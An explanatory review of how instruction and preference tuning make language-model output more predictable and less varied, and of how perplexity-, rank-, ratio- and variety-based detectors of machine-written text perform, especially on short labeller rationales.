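Developers turn a base model into an assistant by tuning it on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preference labels. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effect with a "branching factor", which is e raised to the mean entropy per token. Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely choices. In the Llama models they studied, tuned versions had a branching factor two to five times lower than base versions. At the start of a response the difference could be tenfold,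 for example 1.2 instead of 12. With so few likely alternatives left, temperature and cut-offs change the output much less.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues saw entropy rise. The results most likely differ because Yang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which removes the rare tokens that send a base model off course, though the tasks also differed.

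When Cao and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of their models, entropy fell and surprisal on human text rose, much as they do at a lower temperature. In the largest tuned models, entropy dropped below the surprisal of human text, so the inequality held. Commercial detectors respond to the same difference. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPTZero and Pangram scored model continuations of human-written openings. The two detectors gave text from the base Llama-3-8B average "human" probabilities of 96.7% and 98.8%, respectively, and text from its instruction-tuned version 30.3% and 17.1%.

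A model with low entropy also repeats itself when different people ask it the same thing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, at temperature 1. It returned 42 in 78% of cases and, with 42 ruled out, 37 in 52%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found the same pattern in stories by 20 models, where banning overused names such as Elara led the models to overuse other names instead.

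Jang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, with one answer per request. It gave A every time, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single response, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. On some of their tests, the top answer was so much more probable than the other that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed no more than 2.

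They also measured the problem at each training stage of OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate version. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the output to match the target. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Further training did not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

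### Labellers' preference for familiar text

Some of this concentration may come from human feedback. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that labellers have a "typicality bias", a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process, whatever its other merits. To test this, they used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt, and labellers had rated them equally correct. They measured how typical each response was under two large base models. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating.

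Even when responses are matched on correctness, some of the measured bias could be a preference for better writing. Clear, grammatical, well-organised prose is more predictable than muddled prose, and labellers have good reason to find it more helpful.

In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of those datasets, and another mixed human and machine labels. Models therefore show this tendency too, so a preference for typical responses would be a poor sign that a person chose between them.

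Zhang and colleagues also work out what tuning would do with such a bias. Suppose the reward for a response is its true merit plus α times its log-probability under the base model. Preference tuning maximises reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best possible tuned model then gives a response y a probability proportional to

(base probability of y)^γ × e^(merit of y / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

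Among equally good responses, only the first factor matters, and it has the same form as a lower temperature. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and three equally good responses with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have new probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. These match the figures for temperature 0.5 in the table above, except that the choice is now between whole responses. When β is small, even a slight preference for familiar text has a large effect on these probabilities.

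The strength of the effect in practice is less clear. The HelpSteer estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, are for the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If labellers respond to the average, the exponent for responses of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and 100 tokens, that is about 1.06 rather than 6.7. In that case, typicality bias would sharpen the output only a little, and something else would have to explain most of the loss.

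Tülu 3, another openly documented model, shows a similar pattern across its training stages. Zhang and colleagues asked each version for poems and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Preference tuning nearly halved the remaining diversity, but the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was learning to imitate demonstrations and had not yet been trained on preference labels. Jang and colleagues likewise found a large increase in error in a Mistral model whose published tuning included no preference stage.

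Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked the preference-tuned Tülu model for several poems at once, each with a stated probability, diversity returned to about 30%. A labeller could prompt a chatbot the same way and pick one of the less obvious answers.

### Models that are too varied

Tuning does not always leave a model less varied than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models with human data. They calculated how often two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model varies less than people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, they measured the structural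 similarity of two solutions instead of exact matches. Both Google Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, while both Qwen models were more varied, with the lowest ratio at 0.74.

They then fine-tuned the models further on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio on every survey came within 10% of the human level. With fewer examples, the ratio could move further from that level. For the one model that had started near 1, it rose to 2.22 on one of the surveys before falling back. The programming ratios also moved towards 1, some from above and others from below.

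The results fit the entropy argument, although these models have only two to four billion parameters and matching answers are not the same as low surprisal. A model that imitates a large enough sample of human answers moves towards human variety, and it becomes too uniform or too varied when it has too little training data or is rewarded for something else. The assistants that labellers can open in a browser tend to write predictable text because they have had the usual tuning. A model fine-tuned on several thousand genuine rationales might be no more predictable than the labellers who wrote them.

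## How do perplexity-based detectors work, and how accurate are they?

The simplest perplexity-based detector computes a text's mean log-likelihood under a scoring model,

ℓ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

and flags the text if ℓ is above a threshold. This is mean surprisal with the sign reversed, so a high value means low perplexity.

Perplexity-based detection is already quite accurate on some texts. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared length-matched human and chatbot answers to everyday questions. With GPT-2 Small as the scoring model, the median perplexity was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. On a second set of questions, it was 40 for human answers and 18 for those of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Across five scoring models, the AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.93, and larger scoring models were not reliably better. But both chatbots date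 from 2022–2023, and AUROC does not measure the detection rate at a low FPR.

### Ranks instead of probabilities

A token's probability depends partly on how many sensible continuations there are. After "The capital of France is", the most likely word might have a probability of 0.95, but the most likely first word of a new paragraph might have a probability of only 0.05. A text made up of the most likely word at each step could therefore have a high or low mean log-likelihood, depending on its subject.

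*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) addressed this by using each word's rank in the scoring model's predictions, ordered from most to least likely. In both cases above, the most likely word has rank 1. The tool colours words green if they rank in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. Machine text is mostly green and yellow, because decoding settings such as a low temperature or a top-k cut-off favour high-ranked words.

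GLTR colours each word in a text by its rank among a language model's predictions. In a test on 150 machine-written and 150 human-written articles, a classifier that used the share of words in each colour had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. The human articles contained words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine articles. However, one of the three machine sources sampled only from its 40 highest-ranked words, so it rarely produced low-ranked ones, which favoured the rank-based classifier. In a study with 35 students, the colours raised accuracy at distinguishing real texts from generated ones from 54% to 72%.

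Later detectors use LogRank, the average logarithm of each token's rank. Its advantage over log-likelihood is small and depends on the generator. On news articles written by five untuned models, LogRank had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for log-likelihood, but on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, LogRank's AUROC was slightly lower than log-likelihood's.

### Comparing a text with altered copies

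Ranks leave part of the problem in place, because a text on an obscure subject contains low-ranked names and terms no matter who wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered copies of itself, which share its subject. Their score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over the altered copies x̃

A second model (T5) makes each copy by replacing random two-word spans until it has replaced 15% of the words. The detector makes about 100 copies and divides d by the standard deviation of their log-probabilities.

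The method assumes that a model's own text sits near a local peak of that model's probability, so most small changes make it less likely. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities, so small changes to their text can raise or lower its probability. Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-probability of −300, and its altered copies average −320 with a standard deviation of 8. The score is the drop divided by the standard deviation, or 20/8 = 2.5. A human passage at −360 whose copies average −362, with the same standard deviation, scores 0.25. Because the score measures the drop relative to the copies, a difficult subject that lowers all the probabilities together has little effect.

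DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles, against 0.83 for log-likelihood, when the model that wrote the text also scored it. Someone checking a labeller's work can rarely use the model that wrote the text. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) scored text with GPT-Neo, a small open model, and DetectGPT's AUROC fell to 0.82 for ChatGPT text and 0.62 for GPT-4 text. Plain log-likelihood, with the same scoring model, had 0.94 and 0.82, so DetectGPT's use of altered copies made detection worse without the generating model.

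### Comparing each token with its alternatives

DetectGPT is also slow, because it has to score every altered copy separately. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and compares each token with the other tokens that could have filled the same position. The scoring model computes probabilities for all of them in a single pass over the text. In Bao and colleagues' speed test, this cut the running time from about 22 hours to 4 minutes.

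If one model does all the work, the score is

d(x) = (Σᵢ Hᵢ − Σᵢ Sᵢ) / √(Σᵢ Vᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the surprisal of the actual token at position i, Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's prediction there (the expected surprisal), and Vᵢ is the variance of that surprisal. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the text's total surprisal falls below its expected value. At a position where three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected surprisal is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.56. The most likely word has a surprisal of 0.51, which is 0.39 below expectation. A text with the most likely word at 25 such positions would score 3.4.

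Bao and colleagues found that human texts scored around 0 and machine texts around 3. They attribute the difference to pre-training. This explanation has the same problem as Basani and Chen's claim, because a model that samples at temperature 1 without a cut-off and scores its own text has an expected score of exactly 0. Tuning or sharper decoding settings would make the score positive.

Fast-DetectGPT, using two small open models for scoring, had an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT text and 0.91 on GPT-4 text, better than log-likelihood on both. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories.

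### The capybara problem

A detector normally sees only the text, without the prompt that led to it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a problem, using a few sentences GPT-4 wrote when asked about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Anyone who knows the prompt would expect "capybara" next to "astrophysics", but a scoring model without the prompt assigns that pairing a very low probability. The text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, so a perplexity threshold would classify it as human. DetectGPT also classified it as human.

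Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity by the log-perplexity one would expect from a machine at the same positions. It uses two closely related models. Model a does the scoring, and model b supplies the predictions that serve as the yardstick:

log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log a(tᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ b(v) log a(v)

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The inner sum in the second line runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models' probabilities depend on the preceding text. In the default version, a is Falcon-7B-Instruct and b is its base model. A low B means the text is less surprising than a machine's choices would have been, and the detector flags text with a B below 0.901.

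As an invented example, suppose that at one position model b assigns three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and model a assigns them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected surprisal is the average of a's surprisals, weighted by b's probabilities: 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.93. If the text contains the most likely word, its actual surprisal is only 0.36. Binoculars averages both quantities over the whole text, then divides the actual average by the expected one.

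| Invented text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, ordinary subject | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 | Machine |
| Person, ordinary subject | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 | Human |
| Model, capybara astrophysicist | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 | Machine |
| Person, capybara astrophysicist | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.07 | Human |

No threshold on log-perplexity alone could sort these four texts correctly, because the model's capybara text has a higher log-perplexity than the person's ordinary text. The strange subject raises both quantities in the ratio, so its effect largely cancels out. The real capybara text had a B of 0.73, and Binoculars flagged it.

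Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar correction, but its one-model version uses the same model to compute both the surprisal and the baseline it is compared with, so that model's quirks affect both. Bao and colleagues' two-model version uses the same two quantities as Binoculars but subtracts one from the other and divides the difference by a standard deviation.

The capybara problem, in which text looks surprising because it is scored without its context, also affects rationales. "Response 2 wrongly puts Valparaíso in Peru" is surprising on its own but ordinary to anyone who has read the two responses. A developer has the prompt and both responses on file, and could put them before the rationale when computing its surprisal. This would also make human-written rationales more predictable, so the detector would need a separate threshold. None of the detectors in this section uses this context.

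In 2024, Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. On a varied collection of answers to instructions, it flagged 92% of GPT-3's answers and 90% of GPT-4's.

### The missing half of the likelihood ratio

All these scores compare a text only with what language models would write, which leaves out the human half of Smirnov's likelihood ratio. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that for any false positive rate, the test with the highest true positive rate is a threshold on that ratio, or equally on its logarithm:

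log Λ(x) = log p(x | AI) − log p(x | human)

Plain perplexity approximates the first term alone, so it in effect assumes that people are equally likely to write all texts of a given length.

If a chatbot writes "Response 1 is more detailed" in one of every 1,000 explanations and labellers write it in one of every 200, Λ is 0.2, so the sentence is evidence that a person wrote the explanation, even though its perplexity is low. Binoculars doesn't solve this problem, because its baseline comes from another model rather than from human writing. It gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and put three of 11 famous texts on the machine side of its threshold. A language model would readily produce such passages, but so would a person quoting them. The same problem may affect formal writing on a larger scale.

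*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) estimates both terms by training two "soft prompts" for an ordinary language model, which itself stays unchanged. A soft prompt is a series of vectors (64 in this case) that training adjusts directly and that need not correspond to any words. One prompt is trained to make machine text predictable to the model, and the other to make human text predictable.

Let C(x, c) be the surprisal of text x when prompt c precedes it. Each prompt trains on pairs of texts, one from its own class and one from the other, to minimise

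C(own, c) + max(0, 1 + C(own, c) − C(other, c))

The first part rewards the prompt for making its own class predictable. The second is a penalty that disappears only when the other class is more surprising by at least 1. Without it, both prompts might simply make all text more predictable. The detector's score for a new text is

C(x, human prompt) − C(x, AI prompt)

which is an estimate of log Λ. If a rationale has a surprisal of 2.9 after the human prompt and 2.6 after the AI prompt, its score is 0.3, which leans towards a machine.

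Jiang and colleagues also tested each prompt separately, measuring how much it improved the prediction of a text over no prompt. At an FPR of 5%, the AI prompt alone caught 46.7% of machine text, the human prompt alone caught 80.7%, and the two together caught 88.5%. This is good evidence that it is worth estimating the term that perplexity leaves out. But when they removed the penalty and trained each prompt only to predict its own class, the combined score caught 65.9%. Much of SPADE's accuracy therefore comes from training it to separate the classes, and its score is not a literal ratio of probabilities.

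### Accuracy on unaltered text

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared these detectors on two public benchmarks, RAID and EvoBench. RAID contains abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. From EvoBench, they used social media posts, peer reviews, biomedical answers and stories. The table gives the average true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate with three scoring models, of which Qwen3-8B was the main one.

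| Detector | RAID, Qwen3 | EvoBench, Qwen3 | RAID, Llama 3.1 | EvoBench, Llama 3.1 | RAID, Falcon | EvoBench, Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 8.2% | 49.3% | 7.5% | 36.9% | 7.9% | 29.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.9% | 30.1% | 62.1% | 55.6% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Binoculars | 37.1% | 33.4% | 70.1% | 56.9% | 67.5% | 52.3% |
| SPADE | 84.0% | 92.9% | 79.9% | 89.5% | 66.9% | 78.0% |

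With Qwen3, mean log-likelihood was the worst of the four methods on RAID and the second best on EvoBench. It beat Binoculars on EvoBench mainly because of stories (89% against 51%) and biomedical answers (62% against 24%). Binoculars did better on peer reviews (52% against 38%).

A likely explanation is that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for the entropy of the scoring model's predictions, which can itself help identify machine text. Machine text can make the scoring model confident about what comes next, which lowers the entropy. On the stories, entropy alone caught 86% of machine text, so correcting for it removed useful evidence. On the peer reviews, it caught only 10.5%, and the correction helped. Results with different scoring models also fit this explanation. Across EvoBench, entropy alone caught 43% with Qwen3, 27% with Llama and 10% with Falcon, and both corrected detectors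 beat log-likelihood with Llama and Falcon. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's more recent training, which includes reasoning and instruction-following, changed its probabilities in a way that hurts these methods.

On RAID, log-likelihood did badly with every scoring model, even though its AUROC with Qwen3 was 0.78. This can only happen if a small group of human texts is more predictable than nearly all the machine texts, so that a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging most of that group also misses almost all the machine texts. One possible cause is that the scoring model memorised some of the human texts in training. In feedback data, labellers who reuse stock phrases could have the same effect.

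SPADE has an advantage over the zero-shot methods because it learned from about 32,000 pairs of human and machine texts. Training alone doesn't explain its lead, because the strongest rival trained on the same data caught 68.7% on EvoBench and only 22.8% on RAID. Binoculars narrowly beat SPADE on RAID when Falcon was the scoring model. SPADE is also weaker on text from base models, where its average AUROC on RAID fell from 0.94 to 0.78, but this matters less here because most labellers who use a model would use a tuned assistant.

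These figures are probably optimistic for feedback work. The 5% false positive rate was set on human texts in the test sets, so a developer would need rationales known to be human-written to set a comparable threshold. RAID came out in 2024, and its generators, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are older than the assistants that labellers use today. The figures also cover only text that nobody had paraphrased or otherwise disguised.

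### A near-zero false positive rate

La Cava and Tagarelli reported much better figures in *Luminol-AIDetect* (April 2026). Their detector shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and measures perplexity before and after. They argue that a model's text flows smoothly from one sentence to the next, so shuffling tends to disrupt it more than it disrupts human text. From the two perplexities, the detector calculates several features, such as their difference and ratio. It then checks whether each value is more probable under a curve fitted to human texts or one fitted to machine texts of the same kind, and takes a majority vote. This also restores the human half of the likelihood ratio, but for a few summary numbers instead of the whole text.

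On RAID, the method wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts. La Cava and Tagarelli also tested Binoculars on RAID and found that it caught 98.3% of machine texts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%, but Jiang and colleagues found that it caught only 37% to 70% at an FPR of 5%. The two papers' results for plain log-likelihood differ even more. It caught about 95% of machine texts in one paper and 8% in the other, both at an FPR close to 5%.

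Differences between the evaluations could explain part of this gap. La Cava and Tagarelli used text from all 11 of RAID's generators, whereas Jiang and colleagues used text from seven and a smaller sample. La Cava and Tagarelli also fed log-likelihood into a trained classifier instead of using a simple threshold. Neither paper explains why the gap is so large. Until someone does, the 0.1% figure is better evidence that Luminol-AIDetect can compete with Binoculars under the same conditions than it is of the false-alarm rate a developer would see.

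The method also has a problem with short rationales. If a text has two sentences, a random shuffle leaves them in their original order half the time, and then the perplexity doesn't change. For a single sentence, the detector shuffles the words instead, which is a different test. La Cava and Tagarelli list very short texts as an open problem for all current detectors.

### Short texts

Short texts are hard for every method that averages over tokens, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. Suppose a detector's average scores for human and machine texts are two standard deviations apart at 200 tokens. If tokens were independent, the gap at 25 tokens would be 2/√8, or about 0.7 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores and an FPR of 5%, the TPR would fall from 64% to 17%. Janga and Zhan measured a similar drop for GPT-2 surprisal.

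Text length also affects how well a fixed threshold works. Under the same assumption of independence, Binoculars' average ratio stays the same at any length, but individual ratios vary more in shorter texts. A threshold like 0.901, if it came from essays, would therefore wrongly flag more people who wrote only a sentence or two. Fast-DetectGPT divides by a standard deviation that grows with the square root of the length, which keeps the spread of human scores roughly constant. But its scores for machine text fall as texts get shorter, so it is more likely to miss a short machine text. In the earlier example, where a text always took the likeliest of three words, the score was 3.4 for 25 tokens but would be 6.9 for 100.

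In tests on real texts, longer passages were mostly easier to detect. When Bao and colleagues cut stories to different lengths, Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy rose steadily with the number of words. DetectGPT's accuracy rose less consistently, and on GPT-4 text it fell beyond 90 words. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that T5 struggles to fill many gaps at once in long passages.

In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) tested Binoculars on texts by models given human examples to imitate. Its AUROC averaged 0.93 across six kinds of text. They also used a stricter measure, which counts only the region where the FPR is at most 5% and the TPR at least 50%. By this measure, Binoculars scored zero on tweets and product reviews, meaning it never caught more than half of the machine texts at an FPR of 5% or less. On student essays, it beat every other detector they tested, including a commercial one. They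 conclude that perplexity and cross-perplexity are unreliable on short texts. Tweets and essays also differ in subject and style. Imitation alone can't explain the failure on tweets, because the models imitated human examples for the essays too.

The same weakness appears on the social media posts in EvoBench. With Qwen3, log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught between 6% and 8.5% of the machine-written posts, barely more than the 5% of human posts they flagged. SPADE caught 88%, and a conventional trained classifier, RoBERTa, caught 76%. When Jiang and colleagues cut EvoBench's stories to 75 tokens, SPADE had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Training evidently makes detectors more accurate on short texts. But nearly all of the preference explanations in HelpSteer3 are shorter than 75 tokens, and these tests include no results for SPADE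 at 15 or 30 tokens.

A developer could get around the length problem by pooling a labeller's rationales. Twenty rationales of 25 tokens each make 500 tokens, which would raise the TPR in the calculation above to about 94% if the labeller used a model for all of them. Pooling also strengthens the effect of any habit that makes an honest labeller's writing predictable, since the habit recurs in every rationale and doesn't average out.

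None of these evaluations used rationales or other text from paid labellers. EvoBench's peer reviews are probably the closest substitute, since reviewers also judge someone else's work and give reasons. With Qwen3 and a false positive rate of 5%, log-likelihood caught 38% of the machine-written reviews, Fast-DetectGPT 50%, Binoculars 52% and SPADE 89%. But a peer review is usually much longer than a preference explanation, and reviewers don't write large numbers of them each week from the same guidelines.

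## Does measuring variety improve on measuring predictability?

Perplexity averages surprisal over a whole text, so it doesn't measure how evenly the surprisal is spread within that text. It also can't show whether ten labellers who should have worked separately all wrote much the same thing, because that requires comparing their texts.

### Variety within one text

The five-token Texts A and B from earlier have mean surprisals of 0.75 and 1.86. The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of tokens. This gives 0.12/4 = 0.03 for Text A and 9.13/4 = 2.3 for Text B. Text B's mean is about two and a half times Text A's, but its variance is about 75 times as large.

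DivEye, Basani and Chen's detector, calculates nine statistics from the surprisals that GPT-2 assigns to a text's tokens. Several use first differences (each token's surprisal minus the previous token's) or second differences (each first difference minus the previous one). Text B's surprisals of 0.69, 3.91, 0.51, 1.20 and 3.00 have first differences of 3.22, −3.40, 0.69 and 1.80, and second differences of −6.62, 4.09 and 1.11.

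| Calculated from | Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisals | Mean | Predictability |
| Surprisals | Variance | Spread around the mean |
| Surprisals | Skewness | Whether a few tokens are far more surprising than the rest |
| Surprisals | Kurtosis | How extreme the outliers are |
| First differences | Mean | Net change from the first token to the last |
| First differences | Variance | Size of the jumps between neighbouring tokens |
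| Second differences | Variance | How sharply the jumps themselves change |
| Second differences | Entropy | How widely the values scatter over 20 bins |
| Second differences | Autocorrelation | How strongly each value predicts the next |

The differences capture the order of the tokens, which the first four statistics ignore. The surprisal sequences 1, 1, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3 have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, but the variance of their first differences is 1.33 for the first and 5.33 for the second. Basani and Chen argue that people write in bursts, with surprising words among routine ones, and that models spread surprise too evenly.

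One of the nine statistics, the mean first difference, can't detect abrupt changes in topic or tone as they intend. The intermediate values cancel out, leaving only the last surprisal minus the first, divided by the number of steps. For Text B that is (3.00 − 0.69)/4 = 0.58, regardless of the values in between. The statistic was still among the most influential features in their classifier, which may have learned something about how the benchmark's texts begin and end.

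Their direct evidence for the idea is the essay comparison described earlier, in which surprisal varied less in GPT-4-Turbo's essays than in human ones, and some human essays had very high variance. The comparison supports the direction of the effect for essays, but they present it as histograms and don't give an error rate for variance alone.

### What DivEye adds on benchmarks

DivEye passes its nine numbers to XGBoost, a standard method that trains many decision trees on labelled examples. Basani and Chen call the features zero-shot because GPT-2 needs no extra training, but the detector as a whole is supervised. The table shows DivEye's AUROC on MAGE, a benchmark with text from more than 27 models. BiScope is another trained classifier that uses a scoring model's predictions, and Longformer is a language model fine-tuned to classify text directly.

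| Detector | Trained on labelled texts | Mixed subjects and models | Unseen model | Unseen subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogRank | No | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Binoculars | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| BiScope | Yes | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| DivEye | Yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Longformer | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Most of DivEye's lead over Binoculars on the mixed test could come from training, since BiScope comes within 0.02 of it. DivEye's lead over BiScope is much larger when the model or subject is new, as it usually is when checking feedback data. But DivEye correctly classified only 74% of the human texts in the mixed test, so at that threshold it would wrongly flag about a quarter of honest work.

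On RAID, DivEye caught 93.6% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 79.0% for Binoculars and 94.9% for the best fine-tuned classifier. The paper's results on a MAGE test with unseen subjects and models are inconsistent. It reports that DivEye caught 99.6% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.946, but it gives the AUROC as 0.87 in one place and 0.92 in another.

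Keeping the classifier and changing only its inputs better isolates the value of variety. With only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, DivEye's AUROC on the mixed test was 0.82. Adding the five statistics that depend on token order raised it to 0.88. When Basani and Chen removed one feature at a time, dropping the entropy of the second differences caused the largest loss (0.026), followed by skewness (0.024). Dropping mean surprisal caused a loss of only 0.001. This suggests that how surprisal varies across a text provides evidence that its average doesn't capture. It doesn't show that predictability is irrelevant, because the other features carry much of the same information.

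Basani and Chen also gave the classifier other detectors' scores alongside DivEye's features. They report that this raised accuracy by up to 18.7 percentage points over the other detector alone. The more useful comparison is with DivEye alone, which already had an accuracy of 78.2%.

| Other detector | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with DivEye | Change from DivEye alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 61.3% | 80.0% | +1.9 points |
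| DetectLLM | 66.9% | 79.3% | +1.2 points |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 67.7% | 81.7% | +3.5 points |
| Binoculars | 65.5% | 76.6% | −1.5 points |
| BiScope | 75.1% | 84.5% | +6.4 points |

DivEye accounts for most of the 18.7-point gain for RADAR, a supervised detector. Pairing DivEye with BiScope is the clearest case of two methods contributing different evidence. All these results are for text as the model wrote it, so paraphrased text needs separate tests.

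### Variance in a 30-token rationale

Variance takes more text to estimate reliably than an average does, because squaring gives outliers extra weight. Suppose 29 tokens of a rationale have a surprisal variance of 1, and the thirtieth is a typo with a surprisal 10 above their mean. The variance of the whole rationale is 4.3. In a 500-token essay, the same typo would raise the variance from 1 to only 1.2. Skewness and kurtosis use third and fourth powers, so they are even more sensitive to outliers. A 30-token text has only 28 second differences to spread over 20 bins, so their entropy depends heavily on chance.

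Basani and Chen found that DivEye was less accurate on shorter texts. On the mixed MAGE test, its AUROC was 0.62 when they cut texts to 10 tokens and 0.88 at 256. It may also be less accurate on rationales than on essays. For five commercial models, AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 on essays but between 0.84 and 0.92 on Yelp reviews, which are probably more like rationales because they are informal evaluations. A developer could make the statistics more stable by pooling a labeller's rationales, but should calculate the differences within each rationale so that the joins between rationales don't count as jumps.

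For a single preference explanation, then, there is little reason to expect within-text variety to rescue a detector that fails on mean surprisal.

### Comparing texts with one another

A developer can compare several labellers' rationales for the same item, or one labeller's rationales for many items. The simplest measures count shared wording. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares this family of measures, including a self-repetition score based on sequences of four words:

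log(1 + Σᵢ Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of other texts that contain the text's i-th four-word sequence.

Compression measures repetition across the whole set. A program such as gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive texts shrink more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means less variety.

Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. This measure can match "The date is wrong" with "It gives an incorrect year", although the two sentences have no words in common.

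Suppose ten labellers explain the same preference, and one of them writes "Response 1 is more accurate and provides a clearer explanation". Two others submit the same sentence with "offers" or "gives" instead of "provides". Any two of these three rationales share 9 of 11 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.82. But ten texts form 45 pairs, and only three of those are near-copies. If the other 42 pairs have an average similarity of 0.10, the overall average is

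(3 × 0.82 + 42 × 0.10) / 45 = 0.15

Near-copies make up 30% of the rationales but raise the average pairwise similarity only from 0.10 to 0.15. Each text's similarity to its closest match distinguishes the copies much more clearly, since it is 0.82 for the three copies and might be 0.2 for the others. Self-repetition scores also distinguish them. Each copy contains three four-word sequences that appear in both of the others, so it scores ln 7 = 1.95, while a rationale with no shared sequences scores 0.

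The calculation would give the same result if three honest labellers picked up that phrasing from the guidelines. It also requires more overlap between labellers than most feedback projects have. NVIDIA's team collected three to five judgments per HelpSteer3 record, which gives three to ten pairs. A developer would probably have to check whether the same two labellers write alike across many records.

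Length can distort these comparisons too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* measured a compression ratio of 2.62 for human-written news articles and 2.36 for GPT-4's summaries of them. The articles seem less varied, but they are about eight times as long. Human summaries of roughly the same length as GPT-4's had a ratio of 2.28. When all summaries were cut to the same length, model summaries were less varied than human ones by both compression and shared wording. BERTScore, which uses embeddings, hardly separated them (0.683 for the human summaries and 0.684 for GPT-4's).

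### Before and after chatbots

In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) compared survey answers from 2021 with answers from 2023 and 2024. They had four OpenAI models answer each survey question at five temperatures, then measured the embedding similarity between each participant's answer and the closest of these 20 model answers. The similarity was above 0.9 for one of 643 answers from 2021 (0.16%) and 40 of 1,884 later answers (2.12%).

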